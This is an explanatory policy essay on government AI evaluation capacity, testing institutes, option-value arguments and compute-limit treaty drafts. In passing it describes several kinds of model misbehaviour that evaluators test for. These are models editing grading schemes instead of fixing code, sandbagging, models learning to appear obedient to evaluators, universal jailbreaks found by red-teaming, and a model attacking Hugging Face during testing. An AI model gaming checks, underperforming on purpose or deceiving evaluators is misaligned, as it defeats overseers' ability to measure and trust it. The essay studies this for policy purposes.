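# AI evaluation capacity as a precondition for regulation, treaties and verification

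## What evaluation capacity means

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI model, the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot. Testers use it to find out what the model can do, what it tends to do, or whether its developer can prevent it from doing certain things. Evaluation capacity is what testers need to run such tests and have other people trust the results. It has five parts: methods, people, tools, secure facilities and access to models.

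Evaluation capacity matters to lawmakers because many rules for advanced AI, in force or proposed, assume that someone can do the evaluations. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Some people want governments to go much further and agree to a halt, meaning a stop to the development of AI above a stated limit. Those governments might also rely on testers, for instance to decide when it was safe to start again.

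### What testers measure

In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) reviewed many tests and found largely the same parts in them: an ability of interest, a task that stands for it, a system with an exact version and settings, the inputs it receives, and a way of scoring its outputs. A simple test might use 500 chemistry questions with known answers, one fixed wording for presenting them to the model, and a count of the right answers. More elaborate tests give the model a computer and a goal and let it work through many steps.

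Carro and colleagues deal only with abilities. Testers also study how a model tends to behave and whether its safeguards hold. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, studies all three. To test capabilities, for example, its staff built a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a common score) that tracks early signs of self-replication, the ability of a model to copy itself. The institute's director describes the benchmark in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025).

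In a test of tendencies, testers give the model a choice and watch what it does. They might ask it to repair a program, leave the marking scheme open to editing, and count how often the model edits the scheme instead of repairing the program. According to Beaumont, the institute's work in 2025 included stress tests of agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a job over many steps.

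In a test of safeguards, evaluators deliberately try to get past a model's protections. Institute staff, working with OpenAI and Anthropic, attacked the protections that should stop the companies' models from giving dangerous help with biology. They found dozens of weak points, including new universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past a model's refusals on many requests. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on another. For example, it may know how to write an attack program and never write one unasked, but still write one for anybody who phrases the request cleverly.

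A model that completes a task without cheating can do that task, but when a model fails, the fault may lie with the test. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, tools, more computing time or further training. For this reason, Carro and colleagues include the prompting technique, the auxiliary tools and the budget of words or queries among the things a tester must specify.

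The number of attempts a tester allows can change the result of an evaluation. Suppose a model succeeds at a break-in on one attempt in ten, and that the attempts are independent. A tester who allows one attempt has a 10% chance of seeing a success, while a tester who allows twenty has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of seeing at least one. They may well send a minister opposite reports on the same model. The model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and Beaumont describes the institute as still experimenting with ways to detect it.

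### The main institutions

Britain set up the AI Safety Institute, the first government-backed body of its kind, in November 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests models before and after their release.

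The American counterpart has changed its name twice. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since the autumn of 2026 has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The last change follows an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". For now both terms cover the same technologies, as TechRadar explained in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, responsible for reaching voluntary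 agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

The centre's position was unsettled at the end of 2026. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, Reuters reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that a month later the centre had only an acting director and had stopped publishing its research, and that critics feared the White House would alter or mute its findings.

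The EU AI Office, by contrast, is a regulator. It is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's obligations on providers of general-purpose models. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit research organisation in California that is not part of any government or AI company. It is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own, where length is the time a skilled person would take to do the same task.

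Government testers meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which dates from 2024. The AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. The United Kingdom became its coordinator when the name changed, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

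### The five parts of capacity

Methods are the procedures for choosing tasks, scoring them, deciding how much elicitation to attempt and reporting the result. Some of these are now shared. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document that covers, among other things, how to define an evaluation's objectives. Methods are still missing in other areas. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models did not specify how to test them, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, and the AI Office has engaged a group of consultancies and a French state laboratory to develop tools and compliance methods for cyber risk.

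Evaluation staff are scarcer than the budgets alone would suggest. Britain's AI Security Institute says it has over 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a congressional hearing in July 2026 that the government struggles to recruit testers who could easily earn more in the private sector (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*).

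Testers need independence from the company under test as well as skill. The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), objects that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies choose. This fits much of the private market but is too sweeping for Britain, where a government body tests models. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an AI Office workshop about the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators should have.

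Tools are the software that gives a model tasks, records what it does and scores the results, and the computers that run it all. Testers can share software easily, and governments, companies and universities already use Inspect, the British institute's open framework.

Evaluators need secure facilities to protect secrets and to contain the models they test. Testers who want to know whether a model gives correct advice on a weapon need the correct answer for comparison, and that answer may be a state secret. The American centre's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI therefore support testing in classified environments, as Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Containment is needed because models can cause security incidents during testing, as models from OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more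 funding to guard against AI risks*. In one incident, an OpenAI system attacked Hugging Face, a company that provides machine-learning tools.

Access to models varies in timing and depth. Pre-deployment testing, the evaluation of a model before its public release, requires the developer to share a model that nobody outside the company has seen. Depth matters because evaluators cannot tell from a model's refusal whether it could have fulfilled a dangerous request. Edwards reports that developers often give the American centre versions with the safeguards weakened or removed. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

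None of the five parts includes the authority to act on a result. Neither the British nor the American institute can order a company to do anything, as Transformer pointed out in its July 2026 comparison of the two, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The American institute appears to have tested the technology days before the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision. Britain's institute is comparatively well staffed but has no regulatory powers, while the EU has a regulator with strong powers and a small testing unit.

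### How hard alignment might be

Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make advanced AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. Nobody knows how hard this is, and much of the disagreement over AI policy comes from different guesses about it.

In the easy case, companies' current methods, such as training a model on people's judgements of its answers, keep working with modest improvements as models grow more capable. AI can still do great harm, but mostly because people misuse it or deploy it carelessly.

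In the intermediate case, today's methods stop working at some level of ability, perhaps because a model learns to look obedient to its evaluators. Researchers can find better methods, but only with sustained effort, and a company in a hurry may release a dangerous model before they do.

People propose a halt because of the hard case, in which no method within reach works for systems far more capable than people, and developers can learn little about a stronger model from good behaviour in a weaker one. The safe course would then be not to build such systems until the science changed, which might take decades.

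Staff at the British institute assessed the evidence in a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, made public on 30 November 2026. They wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They also said they were highly uncertain. Their assessment is a reason not to count on the easy case, but it does not show which of the other cases a government is in.

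### Rules, treaties and verification

A domestic rule binds companies within a government's reach. The government can demand documents and, if the law allows, fine a company that refuses. It can't enforce voluntary commitments this way. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that leading US companies signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026, promising to create internal oversight teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Trump calls the accord morally binding.

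A treaty binds states, but no government above them can enforce it. No treaty limits how capable an AI model may become. Burnham wants the G20, the group of major economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027, with independent experts able to check how developers manage risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. It is unclear whether states would accept binding limits as part of the compact.

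Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others comply. It does not always require evaluations. If two states promised to train no model with more than a certain amount of computing power, inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use without testing any model. If the states promised to build no model that can design a new pathogen, someone would have to test each side's models in a place where neither side could rig the test or steal a model, and both sides would have to believe the result. Verifying the second promise would require far more in secure facilities and access than a domestic regulator usually needs, because a regulator does not have to convince a rival power.

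### The dispute

The AI For Developing Countries Forum, a non-profit quoted by ITPro, says, "Measurement is the prerequisite for enforcement". The EU's AI Act is a less clear case. Whether a model faces the Act's strictest duties for models depends partly on the computing power used to train it, with a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetical operations, and anyone with the training records can check that figure without running any tests. But the Act also gives the AI Office powers to evaluate models, and the office is still acquiring the methods it needs to use those powers well.

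The other half of the dispute is about money. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, ABC News reports. A bill before Congress would raise that to $20 million, though its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. Britain announced another £120 million for its institute in October 2026. Governments are deciding how much to spend before they know whether the eventual rules will require tests of models, limits on computing power, both, or neither. Supporters of early spending think testers would be useful under almost any of those outcomes, while critics worry that governments will pay for reassurance and put off limits they could set today.

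## The case for building capacity before rules exist

The case for spending early on testers rests on option value, the value of being able to take an action later, whether or not anyone takes it. A town benefits from keeping a fire engine even in a year without fires. Similarly, a government with trained testers, working tools and access to models could adopt a rule that depends on measurement and start applying it, whereas without them it could only pass the rule.

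The argument has three premises. First, building capacity takes longer than a policy window, the limited period in which a binding rule or treaty is politically possible. Second, many different rules would use the same capacity, so a government can start before it knows which rule it will adopt. Third, enough of the capacity survives until the government needs it. Early testing might also teach governments how hard alignment is, a separate benefit that would exist even if no rule ever passed.

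In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026), legal researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, give a very full version of the argument. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and build the ability to regulate well later. They assume that AI has a real chance of changing society as much as the industrial revolution did, within ten years, and that nobody can predict what such systems will be able to do. They also assume that a technology with AI's military uses will eventually need some government oversight, and that the necessary institutions take years to build. Besides evaluation, their programme includes reporting duties for companies, protection for whistleblowers and legal definitions that an agency can update. They value government testing both for its results and for the practice it gives officials.

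### Lead times and policy windows

Winter and Bullock identify the slow parts of the work as recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and information-sharing, and designing powers that are both flexible and lawful. They argue that if governments start only when the risks are unmistakable, the best time for a proportionate response will probably have passed.

*The Evals Gap* (2024), by the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, describes a shortfall between the evaluations that rigorous safety claims would require and those that exist. In Apollo's experience, policymakers and companies overestimate how many good evaluations there are and underestimate how long it takes to develop more. A single high-quality suite can occupy a small research team full-time for several months. Running the tests is often only about a tenth of the total effort and cost, so a government that budgets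 only for test runs leaves most of the work unfunded.

Evaluations take months to build because of problems that nobody foresees. Apollo Research gives the example of SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 software engineering problems taken from real projects, which testers often used as a rough guide to whether a model could speed up AI research. A significant number of the problems turned out to be badly specified or impossible to solve, so the scores developers had reported on the original set were misleading. Repairing the set meant hiring many skilled engineers to check the problems by hand. Lawmakers can also write rules before the methods for applying them exist. The EU's AI Act puts models with "high impact capabilities" in its strictest category, but in 2024 nobody had specified which capabilities those were, so evaluators had to guess what to test for.

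Apollo Research's broader claim about mistaken policymakers is based on conversations with companies, institutes and agencies, and the organisation says it did no systematic interviews. Apollo also earns its income from evaluations and asks for more funding for them. The SWE-bench episode is better evidence because anyone can check it.

Developing a suite of tests takes several months rather than several years, but the time adds up because a government needs many suites. Tests for biological weapons don't measure the risk of cyberattacks, and according to Apollo Research, even the risks that have tests get little more than spot checks. More teams could work in parallel if there were enough qualified people. In 2024, the research group Convergence Analysis found that regulatory agencies were short of staff, money and expertise, and noted that each field of risk needs its own specialists working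 with AI developers. It concluded that legislators were "bottlenecked" because they could not order companies to pass particular safety tests when no reliable tests existed. Britain's institute was less than a year old at the time, and its growth since then has eased the shortage, at least in Britain.

Verification also takes time to prepare. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, led from the University of Oxford, estimates that a crash programme could make a small number of key data centres checkable in about one year, and that more robust systems covering more computing power would take one to three years of intense effort. Devices fitted to network equipment might take only several months. New mechanisms inside chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design and produce the chips and replace a meaningful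 share of those already in use. These estimates concern computing hardware much more than tests of models, but Harack and colleagues also advise states to write their own evaluations now and keep part of the content secret, so that developers and rival states cannot prepare for it.

Much of the thinking here goes back to the political scientist John Kingdon, who argued that major policy change happens when a recognised problem, a worked-out proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, by gabsherm, explains that on Kingdon's account these policy windows are brief and unpredictable, and the organisations with most influence over the response are those that had already refined their proposals and knew the people who mattered. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to an AI crisis that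 might lead to global coordination. Their institute, Chatham House, observes that crises tend to activate existing mechanisms and seldom produce new ones, and it recommends preparing treaties and agreements in advance.

Others think the policy window is already open. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), California had an opportunity, which might not last indefinitely, to establish effective rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote in September that the window was open "for now". He urged Congress to legislate before it adjourned, with requirements that included common testing and independent assessment. Lehane speaks for a company that such a law would regulate, and he wants the duties confined to a handful of well-resourced laboratories. His statement is useful evidence that a leading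 developer publicly accepts mandatory testing, but much weaker evidence about how long the opportunity will last.

None of these writers says how long a window lasts, so the premise that capacity takes longer to build than a window stays open rests on a rough estimate of the first and no estimate of the second. A legislature can also pass a law while it has the votes and set a later starting date, which weakens the premise for domestic law but does not remove it. The EU left two years between adopting its AI Act and starting to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, and even that was not long enough for the AI Office to acquire all the test methods it needs.

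Agreements between rival states are a harder case, because a state may refuse to sign until it can check the others. Suppose two governments would both prefer a joint limit on AI to a race. If neither can see what the other is doing, each has reason to keep going, for fear of being the only one that stopped. The joint limit becomes possible once each can detect cheating quickly. Harack and colleagues therefore write that investment in verification today shapes what is politically possible later, and that failure to develop ways of checking can "lock states into equilibria that they dislike".

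They also estimate that preparation would help some agreements much more than others. States could already verify a scheme for pooling AI resources towards a common goal. They could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. For the detection of emergencies in computing systems, preparation would change the answer from "no" to "maybe". Limits on AI-enabled weapons would remain very difficult to check, because almost any detail of a weapon's design might help an enemy defeat it. Preparation would help most with rules on data centres, including those that a halt would need. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls for a halt agreement that is "ready to implement once the political will to do so exists".

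### Whether different rules would use the same capacity

MIRI is a research non-profit whose staff think that the present course of AI development is likely to end in human extinction. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, two of them, Barnett and Scher (2025), propose building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure needed to halt AI development on demand. They want the world to use it, but argue that building it should be uncontroversial even while people disagree about a halt, and worthwhile even to those who doubt the danger from misaligned AI. The ability to monitor AI projects, evaluate them and enforce restrictions would also help against terrorism and threats to international stability.

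Winter and Bullock disagree with them about almost everything else. They consider a treaty prohibiting frontier AI development a bad idea and unrealistic in the near future, and they expect new technology to do more good than harm over the long run. Yet they tell readers who favour stricter rules to support the same preparations. They apply their argument to two well-known, opposing views of AI's future. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, expects the American government to take over advanced AI in a vast public project, which officials would manage better with good information and qualified staff. Vitalik Buterin, a pioneer of cryptocurrency, wants to avoid that kind of central control by developing defensive technologies, and his preferred future is more likely if governments have alternatives to an emergency takeover.

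Evaluation capacity might also improve rules that would pass without it. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the governor's veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost under $6 million. Winter and Bullock use the case to argue for definitions that an agency can revise. The agency would also need to know when to revise them, which it could learn by testing what cheaper models can do.

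Support is broad, but the supporters have different kinds of capacity in mind. Most of Barnett and Scher's questions about the Off Switch concern chips, computing power and enforcement. Harack and colleagues concentrate on hardware. Winter and Bullock begin with reporting duties, and Lehane wants common tests. A regulator cannot use a register of chips to learn whether a model can help design a pathogen, or a biology test to find an undeclared data centre.

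Some parts of evaluation capacity would transfer more easily than others from one rule to another, so the second premise holds well for people and tools but poorly for access. A specialist who has learned to test models for cyber risk could do so for a domestic regulator or a treaty body. The test software would need some adapting, and a secure laboratory in one country might not satisfy a rival country. Access would transfer least well, because an agreement that lets an American agency test a Google DeepMind model doesn't give anyone access to a model in China.

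### What survives until it is needed

Evaluation capacity is only useful to a government if it still works when a chance to make rules arises, perhaps five years after the first recruits arrived. Convergence Analysis warned in 2024 that safety tests would need continuous development to keep up with the models. Apollo Research expects the "evals gap", the shortfall between the tests needed and the tests available, to widen unless governments and companies put in more effort. More capable models can do more things, so testers have more to cover. The tests also become harder to build. Until shortly before Apollo Research published its analysis, testers could examine most relevant behaviour by asking a model questions and marking the answers. Once models could act as agents, testers had to build whole tasks for them to complete, at much greater cost per test.

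Tests may also have to meet a higher standard. When a result can delay a product by months, Apollo Research expects some companies to criticise the test, question its legitimacy or even go to court. A test that was good enough for a voluntary exercise might then fail the first time a regulator relied on it, even if no model had become too capable for it.

Other parts of capacity should last longer. Winter and Bullock expect an agency that has handled sensitive reports from AI companies for years to handle them more securely in an emergency than a new agency would. Harack and colleagues expect verification systems to be hard to build but, once in place, able to check a large class of computations. A laboratory with good physical security will probably stay useful through several generations of models, while a set of exam questions may be obsolete within one. The third premise therefore applies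 better to some kinds of capacity than to others, and a government can choose which kinds to build.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. They show how the premises fit together and are not estimates of anything.

Suppose a government spends 10 units of money over three years building evaluation capacity, then 4 units a year maintaining it for five years, for a total of 30. In each of those five years, there is an independent 15% chance that a policy window opens. Using the capacity in a window is worth 100 units, and the government can collect that benefit only once.

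The chance that no window opens in five years is 0.85⁵, or about 44%, so the chance that at least one opens is about 56%. The expected benefit is 56% of 100 units, or about 56. Subtracting the cost of 30 leaves the government about 26 units better off on average.

Now suppose that maintenance cannot keep pace with changes in the models, and only half the capacity still works when the government needs it. If half the capacity brings half the benefit, the expected benefit falls to about 28 units and the net value to about −2. The government breaks even if about 54% of the capacity still works.

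| Invented case | Expected benefit | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the capacity still works | 56 | 30 | +26 |
| Half still works | 28 | 30 | −2 |
| All still works, but the chance of a window is 7% a year | 30 | 30 | about 0 |
| 80% still works, and there is a 70% chance that the rule needs measurement | 31 | 30 | +1 |

The two discounts in the last row multiply to remove nearly all of the gain, even though neither assumption sounds pessimistic on its own. Someone who is fairly confident of each premise can therefore still be unsure of the conclusion.

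It may be worth keeping an existing institute even where it would not be worth founding one. If half the capacity survives, the whole project costs 30 units and has an expected benefit of only 28. But a government that had already spent the first 10 units would face only the 20 units of upkeep, so it would do better to carry on.

Winter and Bullock would say that 100 is far too small a benefit. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being a waste of money, the remaining 5% would repay the cost many times over, because the stakes are comparable to the industrial revolution. In the example, a 5% chance of success would cover a cost of 30 if success were worth more than 600, which isn't an absurd figure for such an important technology. But the benefit to count is the difference that testers make to the outcome, which may be a very small part of what is at stake. The same reasoning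 would support chip inspectors, alignment research or anything else with a 5% chance of helping. It is a good reason for governments to spend more on preparing for AI, but they can't use it to decide how much of the money should go to evaluations.

### What would defeat the argument

The case for building evaluation capacity early would be weaker if methods went out of date so quickly that maintaining that capacity meant rebuilding it every year.

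The argument would also fail if no later opportunity to pass rules came. Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, thinks it quite possible that one of the biggest issues in frontier AI will produce no alarming event until it is far too late. Even if one occurs, the political moment could pass before investigators establish that AI played a part. He suggests that anyone trying to shape policy today might not get a better opportunity. If so, a government may do better to pass what rules it can with the testers it has than to build capacity first.

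Winter and Bullock say that most of the preparation they recommend would be redundant if AI progress levelled off well short of transformative systems. If such systems were imminent and serious dangers were already appearing, preparation would not be enough, and governments might have to regulate at once. The MIRI draft adds that some possible developments in AI would make robust monitoring impossible. A government could then have the political will and trained staff but still be unable to check compliance.

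Governments might instead choose rules that don't require measuring models, such as a cap on the computing power used in training. Most of the testers' skills would then go unused. In the example, building capacity early loses money if the chance that the eventual rule requires tests is below about 54%, even if all the capacity remains intact.

The possibility of building capacity quickly on demand is a more serious objection to building early than it looks, because early building then has to do better than waiting. Suppose the government waits until a window opens, then builds the same capacity for the same 10 units. If it could finish in time, its average gain would be about 50 units, roughly twice the gain from building early, since it would have no upkeep and would spend nothing if no window came. If all the early capacity would survive, waiting is better as long as the rushed programme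 delivers more than about 56% of the full benefit. If only 80% of the early capacity would survive, that threshold falls to about 36%.

Some evidence suggests that capacity can be built quickly. Apollo Research estimates that a suite of tests would take months to build, and Harack and colleagues' most hopeful estimate for network devices is also months. AI may shorten the work further. Winter and Bullock mention engineers at some leading companies who report that current models write a large majority of the code for the next generation, and such models can presumably help write tests. But it is hard to see how AI would speed up a security clearance or the negotiation of access to a rival's data centre. Apollo Research also expects officials facing an urgent decision to use whatever evaluations exist at the time rather than wait for better ones, so a rushed programme that finished late might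 have no effect on the decision.

The option-value argument is strongest for capacity that is slow to build and slow to decay, mainly experienced staff, secure facilities and settled terms of access. It is weakest for large stocks of finished tests, which a competent team can produce in months and which may be out of date before anyone needs them. A government persuaded by the argument would keep a permanent team with the means to expand quickly and have it build enough tests each year to stay in practice.

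## The case for limits that do not wait for evaluations

A government can limit the inputs used to train a model even if it cannot measure what the model does. Computing power is the easiest input to limit, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Supporters of a halt argue that the shortage of good tests is a reason to adopt such a limit early.

The idea has a short legal history. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the first working compute threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, though President Trump later revoked the order. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft that Andrea Miotti co-wrote, would have banned the development of AI systems using more than a set amount of computing power.

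The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The total for a training run measures the calculation that went into the model, regardless of chip speed. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a fragment of training text). A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 70 billion × 2.4 trillion, or 10²⁴ FLOP.

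### What the proposed agreement would ban

Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI chose that figure as the upper limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They released the draft in November 2025 and published it in conference proceedings in July 2026. The fifteen-article treaty is for a coalition led by the United States and China and could last for decades.

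| Training computation | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Above 10²² FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Ban |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, unless the coalition grants an exemption |

The upper limit is below what many developers have already reached. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. By the middle of that year, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement counts about 30 above 10²⁵. People could keep using all of these models. Many developers have released their models for anyone to download, and governments cannot take those copies back. But governments could still prevent the large training runs that would make the models much more capable, which is the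 purpose of the 10²³ limit on further training.

For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its training code and data before starting, and could use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The coalition's technical body could pause the run if the model began to show worrying abilities.

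Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so a hobbyist is unlikely to cross the lower threshold by accident. The same chips would take two years to reach 10²⁴. The draft therefore lets people keep up to sixteen such chips unmonitored and requires owners of larger clusters to move them into declared facilities.

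Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they chose to limit computing power as "an available proxy". They set the thresholds low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and setting a threshold too high could be disastrous. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives another reason for low thresholds: training methods will probably improve before any such agreement takes effect. The four authors describe their numbers as guesses that need more study. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), based on answers from 166 experts, also reports that it remains unclear which thresholds would be appropriate or how to set them.

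### Who should have to prove what

The argument for relying on a computing limit starts from the fact that nobody knows how much training would make an AI dangerous. The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Testers can't wait to observe that ability and then report it, so they would have to recognise an earlier warning sign, without knowing how much more training would produce the ability itself.

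Testers may also miss an ability that a model already has, since evaluations only establish a lower bound on what it can do, as MIRI notes in a summary of its research. Even a perfect test of a finished model would come after training, when somebody could already steal the model or its developer could start using it internally. Scher and colleagues point out that once a model can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control how people use it as well as how they train new ones, which would require much more intrusive monitoring. A limit on training compute applies earlier, because an inspector who knows the planned number of parameters and tokens can calculate the total compute before training starts.

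The authors conclude that the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to proceed. Under Article II of their draft, the coalition would assume that any unauthorised training above the limits was aimed at superintelligence. A company with a harmless reason for a larger run would need permission first. Its government could not defend an unauthorised run on the grounds that nobody had shown the model to be dangerous.

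How far the burden should shift depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a dangerous model would do a thousand times as much harm as releasing a safe one would do good. Release is then worthwhile only if the chance that the model is dangerous is below about 0.1%. If experts put that chance at 1%, and a test catches 80% of dangerous models with no false alarms, a model that passes still has a 0.2% chance of being dangerous. The test would have to catch about 90% of dangerous models to justify release. But if the harm were only fifty times the benefit, release would be worthwhile at any risk below about 2%, so the developer could release the model at the experts' 1% estimate without testing it.

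People can therefore agree that the danger point is unknown and that tests are unreliable, but disagree about the limit. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of around 10% for the chance that future advances in AI cause human extinction. That figure covers the technology as a whole, so it is weak evidence about the risk from a single training run just above 10²⁴ FLOP. Dozens of models above that line already exist, and none has caused a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues accept that models at that scale are probably not dangerous with current methods, but they want the margin because a model trained with the same compute a few years from now could be much more capable.

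Reversing the burden of proof can also do harm if the presumption is wrong. Under the draft, members could respond to suspected work on superintelligence with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military force. A state that let a company train an oversized but harmless medical model without permission would be presumed to be building superintelligence. The state would have some protection, because members would have to show that any use of force was necessary and proportionate. But a crude proxy is a riskier basis for a military decision than for a licensing rule.

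### A proposal that relies partly on tests

PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, proposes a treaty that would also restrict training but give evaluations a larger role. Developers could train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee its safety. A model would count as more powerful if it had more than 10¹² parameters, took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or was expected to exceed GPT-4's abilities. Developers would need an international agency's approval for large training runs and, separately, for deployments. Deployment approval would include evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

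PauseAI warns that relying fully on evaluations is not enough, but the agency it proposes could not approve its first deployment without a trusted test for dangerous abilities. The MIRI draft could take effect without such a test, because its ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations requires only counting the operations.

PauseAI's proposal also shows how quickly a fixed number becomes outdated. DeepSeek-V3 was near the state of the art less than a year after PauseAI published this version, yet it is below both numerical limits, with less than a third of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute and about 671 billion parameters. Only the clause about expected abilities would have covered it, and to apply that clause, an official would have had to predict the model's performance before training.

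AI companies tend to favour thresholds based on what a model can do. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes capability thresholds as specific abilities that may make a model an unacceptable risk unless its developer adds safeguards. These thresholds are closer to what people worry about than a count of operations is, but a regulator can enforce them only as well as testers can measure the abilities.

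### How progress wears down a computing limit

The main weakness of a computing limit is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less computing. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third each year. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates from a 3-fold to a 60-fold reduction a year.

Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ FLOP to train with today's methods, a hundred times MIRI's upper limit. A developer could train it within the limit after about four years at the 3-fold rate, but after only a little over one year at the 60-fold rate. In either case, after the same time again, the developer could train it with less than 10²² FLOP, and nobody would monitor the run.

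Researchers estimate the rate by looking for newer models that match an older model's abilities with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this method to check its other estimates, but has too little data to show whether progress is faster for large models or small ones. The 60-fold figure appears in the title of a post on MIRI's own blog and refers to catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the computing needed to match what others have already done falls. It may overstate how fast the computing needed would fall for an ability that no model yet has. Averages can also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

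According to *The Closing Window*, governments would therefore have to keep lowering the threshold, and developers could eventually train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train such a model, computing limits would probably stop working altogether.

A developer can also make a model more capable without a large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several methods that existing thresholds capture poorly. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one. Another is fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. For a model that took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, 1% is 5 × 10²² FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, a run of that size would need approval but would not be banned, and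 a run a tenth of that size would not need approval.

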